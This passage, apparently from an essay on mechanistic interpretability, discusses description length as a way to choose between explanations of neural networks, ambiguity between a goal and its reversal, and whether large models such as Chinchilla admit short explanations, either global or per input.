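Part of this argument carries over to mechanisms. An explanation of a network also has two parts, an algorithm and a mapping, and we can make one simpler by making the other more complicated. If the outputs are the only evidence, we can calculate them from any correct explanation and add a few instructions to produce a false one, such as "the network looks up each output in a table". A correct mechanism that contains more detail than the outputs require will be longer than the false one.

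The argument is weaker once researchers can look inside the network. Suppose a network stores a reward function in one part and plans with another. If a researcher overwrites the stored reward function, an explanation with an indifferent planner predicts that the behaviour will stay the same, while a reasonable explanation predicts a particular change. But this experiment can't rule out the reversed explanation. If the researcher changes the reward function to R′, the new reward function is −R′ under the reversed explanation, and (−p)(−R′) produces the same behaviour as p(R′).

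Reversing the labels 0 and 1 is harmless for a logic gate, but reversing a goal matters a great deal if we plan to help the system get what it wants. Other parts of the network might show which of the two opposite goals is the right one, for instance if they use the same stored values to report whether things are going well. Without such connections, researchers would have to assume which states count as wanting something, because neither a shorter description nor more interventions on the stored goal would tell them.

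Description length also need not match what training favours. Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, argues that simplicity is a property of a statement's form, whereas success on new cases depends on its function. In his formal framework, a vocabulary with a word for every possible fact can express every behaviour in one word, so all behaviours are equally simple. He attributes success on new cases to weakness, which measures how many possible outcomes a statement leaves open. In earlier experiments he cites, choosing weak statements over short ones improved generalisation by 110 to 500 per cent. On his account, short statements tend to generalise because useful vocabularies make weak statements short. His proofs assume that every task is equally likely, which is not true of real training data, but he is still right that a correlation between simplicity and success in one language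 need not hold in another.

A function that is simple to program can be hard for a neural network to learn. For example, a short program can compute parity for any number of inputs, but networks trained by ordinary methods usually have difficulty learning it when there are many inputs.

We could instead measure simplicity by how often training produces each mechanism, giving a mechanism with probability P a length of −log₂ P bits. For the sorting networks of Gatmiry and colleagues, a two-stage mechanism has a length of about 1.9 bits in the first training set-up and about 0 in the second, where every network had a two-stage mechanism. A description in an ordinary language would not change length because someone altered the initial weights. This measure matches training by definition, but researchers can use it only after training many networks and identifying their mechanisms by some other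 method. They can do this for small networks, then check which ordinary measure of simplicity comes closest to this one.

### Models too large for a short explanation

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) objects that even a good measure of simplicity may be of little use if every correct explanation of a large model is enormous. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. If such a short explanation were possible, the commentary argues, engineers could probably build a far smaller model that did the same thing. Much of a model's complexity handles unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and those cases are often the ones that matter for safety.

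The size of the weights sets only an upper limit on how long an explanation has to be, and networks can have thousands of times more parameters than they need to fit their training data. However, language models also store a vast number of separate facts, too many to fit in a paragraph. The objection that a large model has no short explanation that is both complete and true is therefore probably right.

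Simplicity can still help to choose between long explanations. Under the two-part code, a 500-gigabyte explanation ranks above a 600-gigabyte one if both fit the data. In practice, nobody can write out either one, so researchers compare small parts of the explanation and assume the rest stays the same.

Researchers can also explain one input or behaviour at a time. If a model had a billion behaviours, each with a one-kilobyte explanation, the explanations would fill a terabyte, but a person could read any one in a minute. Specifying which explanation applies to a given input would take only about 30 more bits. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed offers some support for this picture, since only a small share of its subcomponents were important at each position in a text. Lindsey and colleagues likewise draw a separate diagram for each prompt.

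A short explanation for each input is easy to find if every input can have a different one, as in a lookup table. Local explanations are more convincing when they reuse the same parts, as with the features that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses in several languages. They also have to hold when the task changes slightly. AI Frontiers describes a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that carried out a particular task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed a little, so other parts of the model must also have been involved. The short explanation had left them out, and tests on the original format hadn't shown that they mattered.
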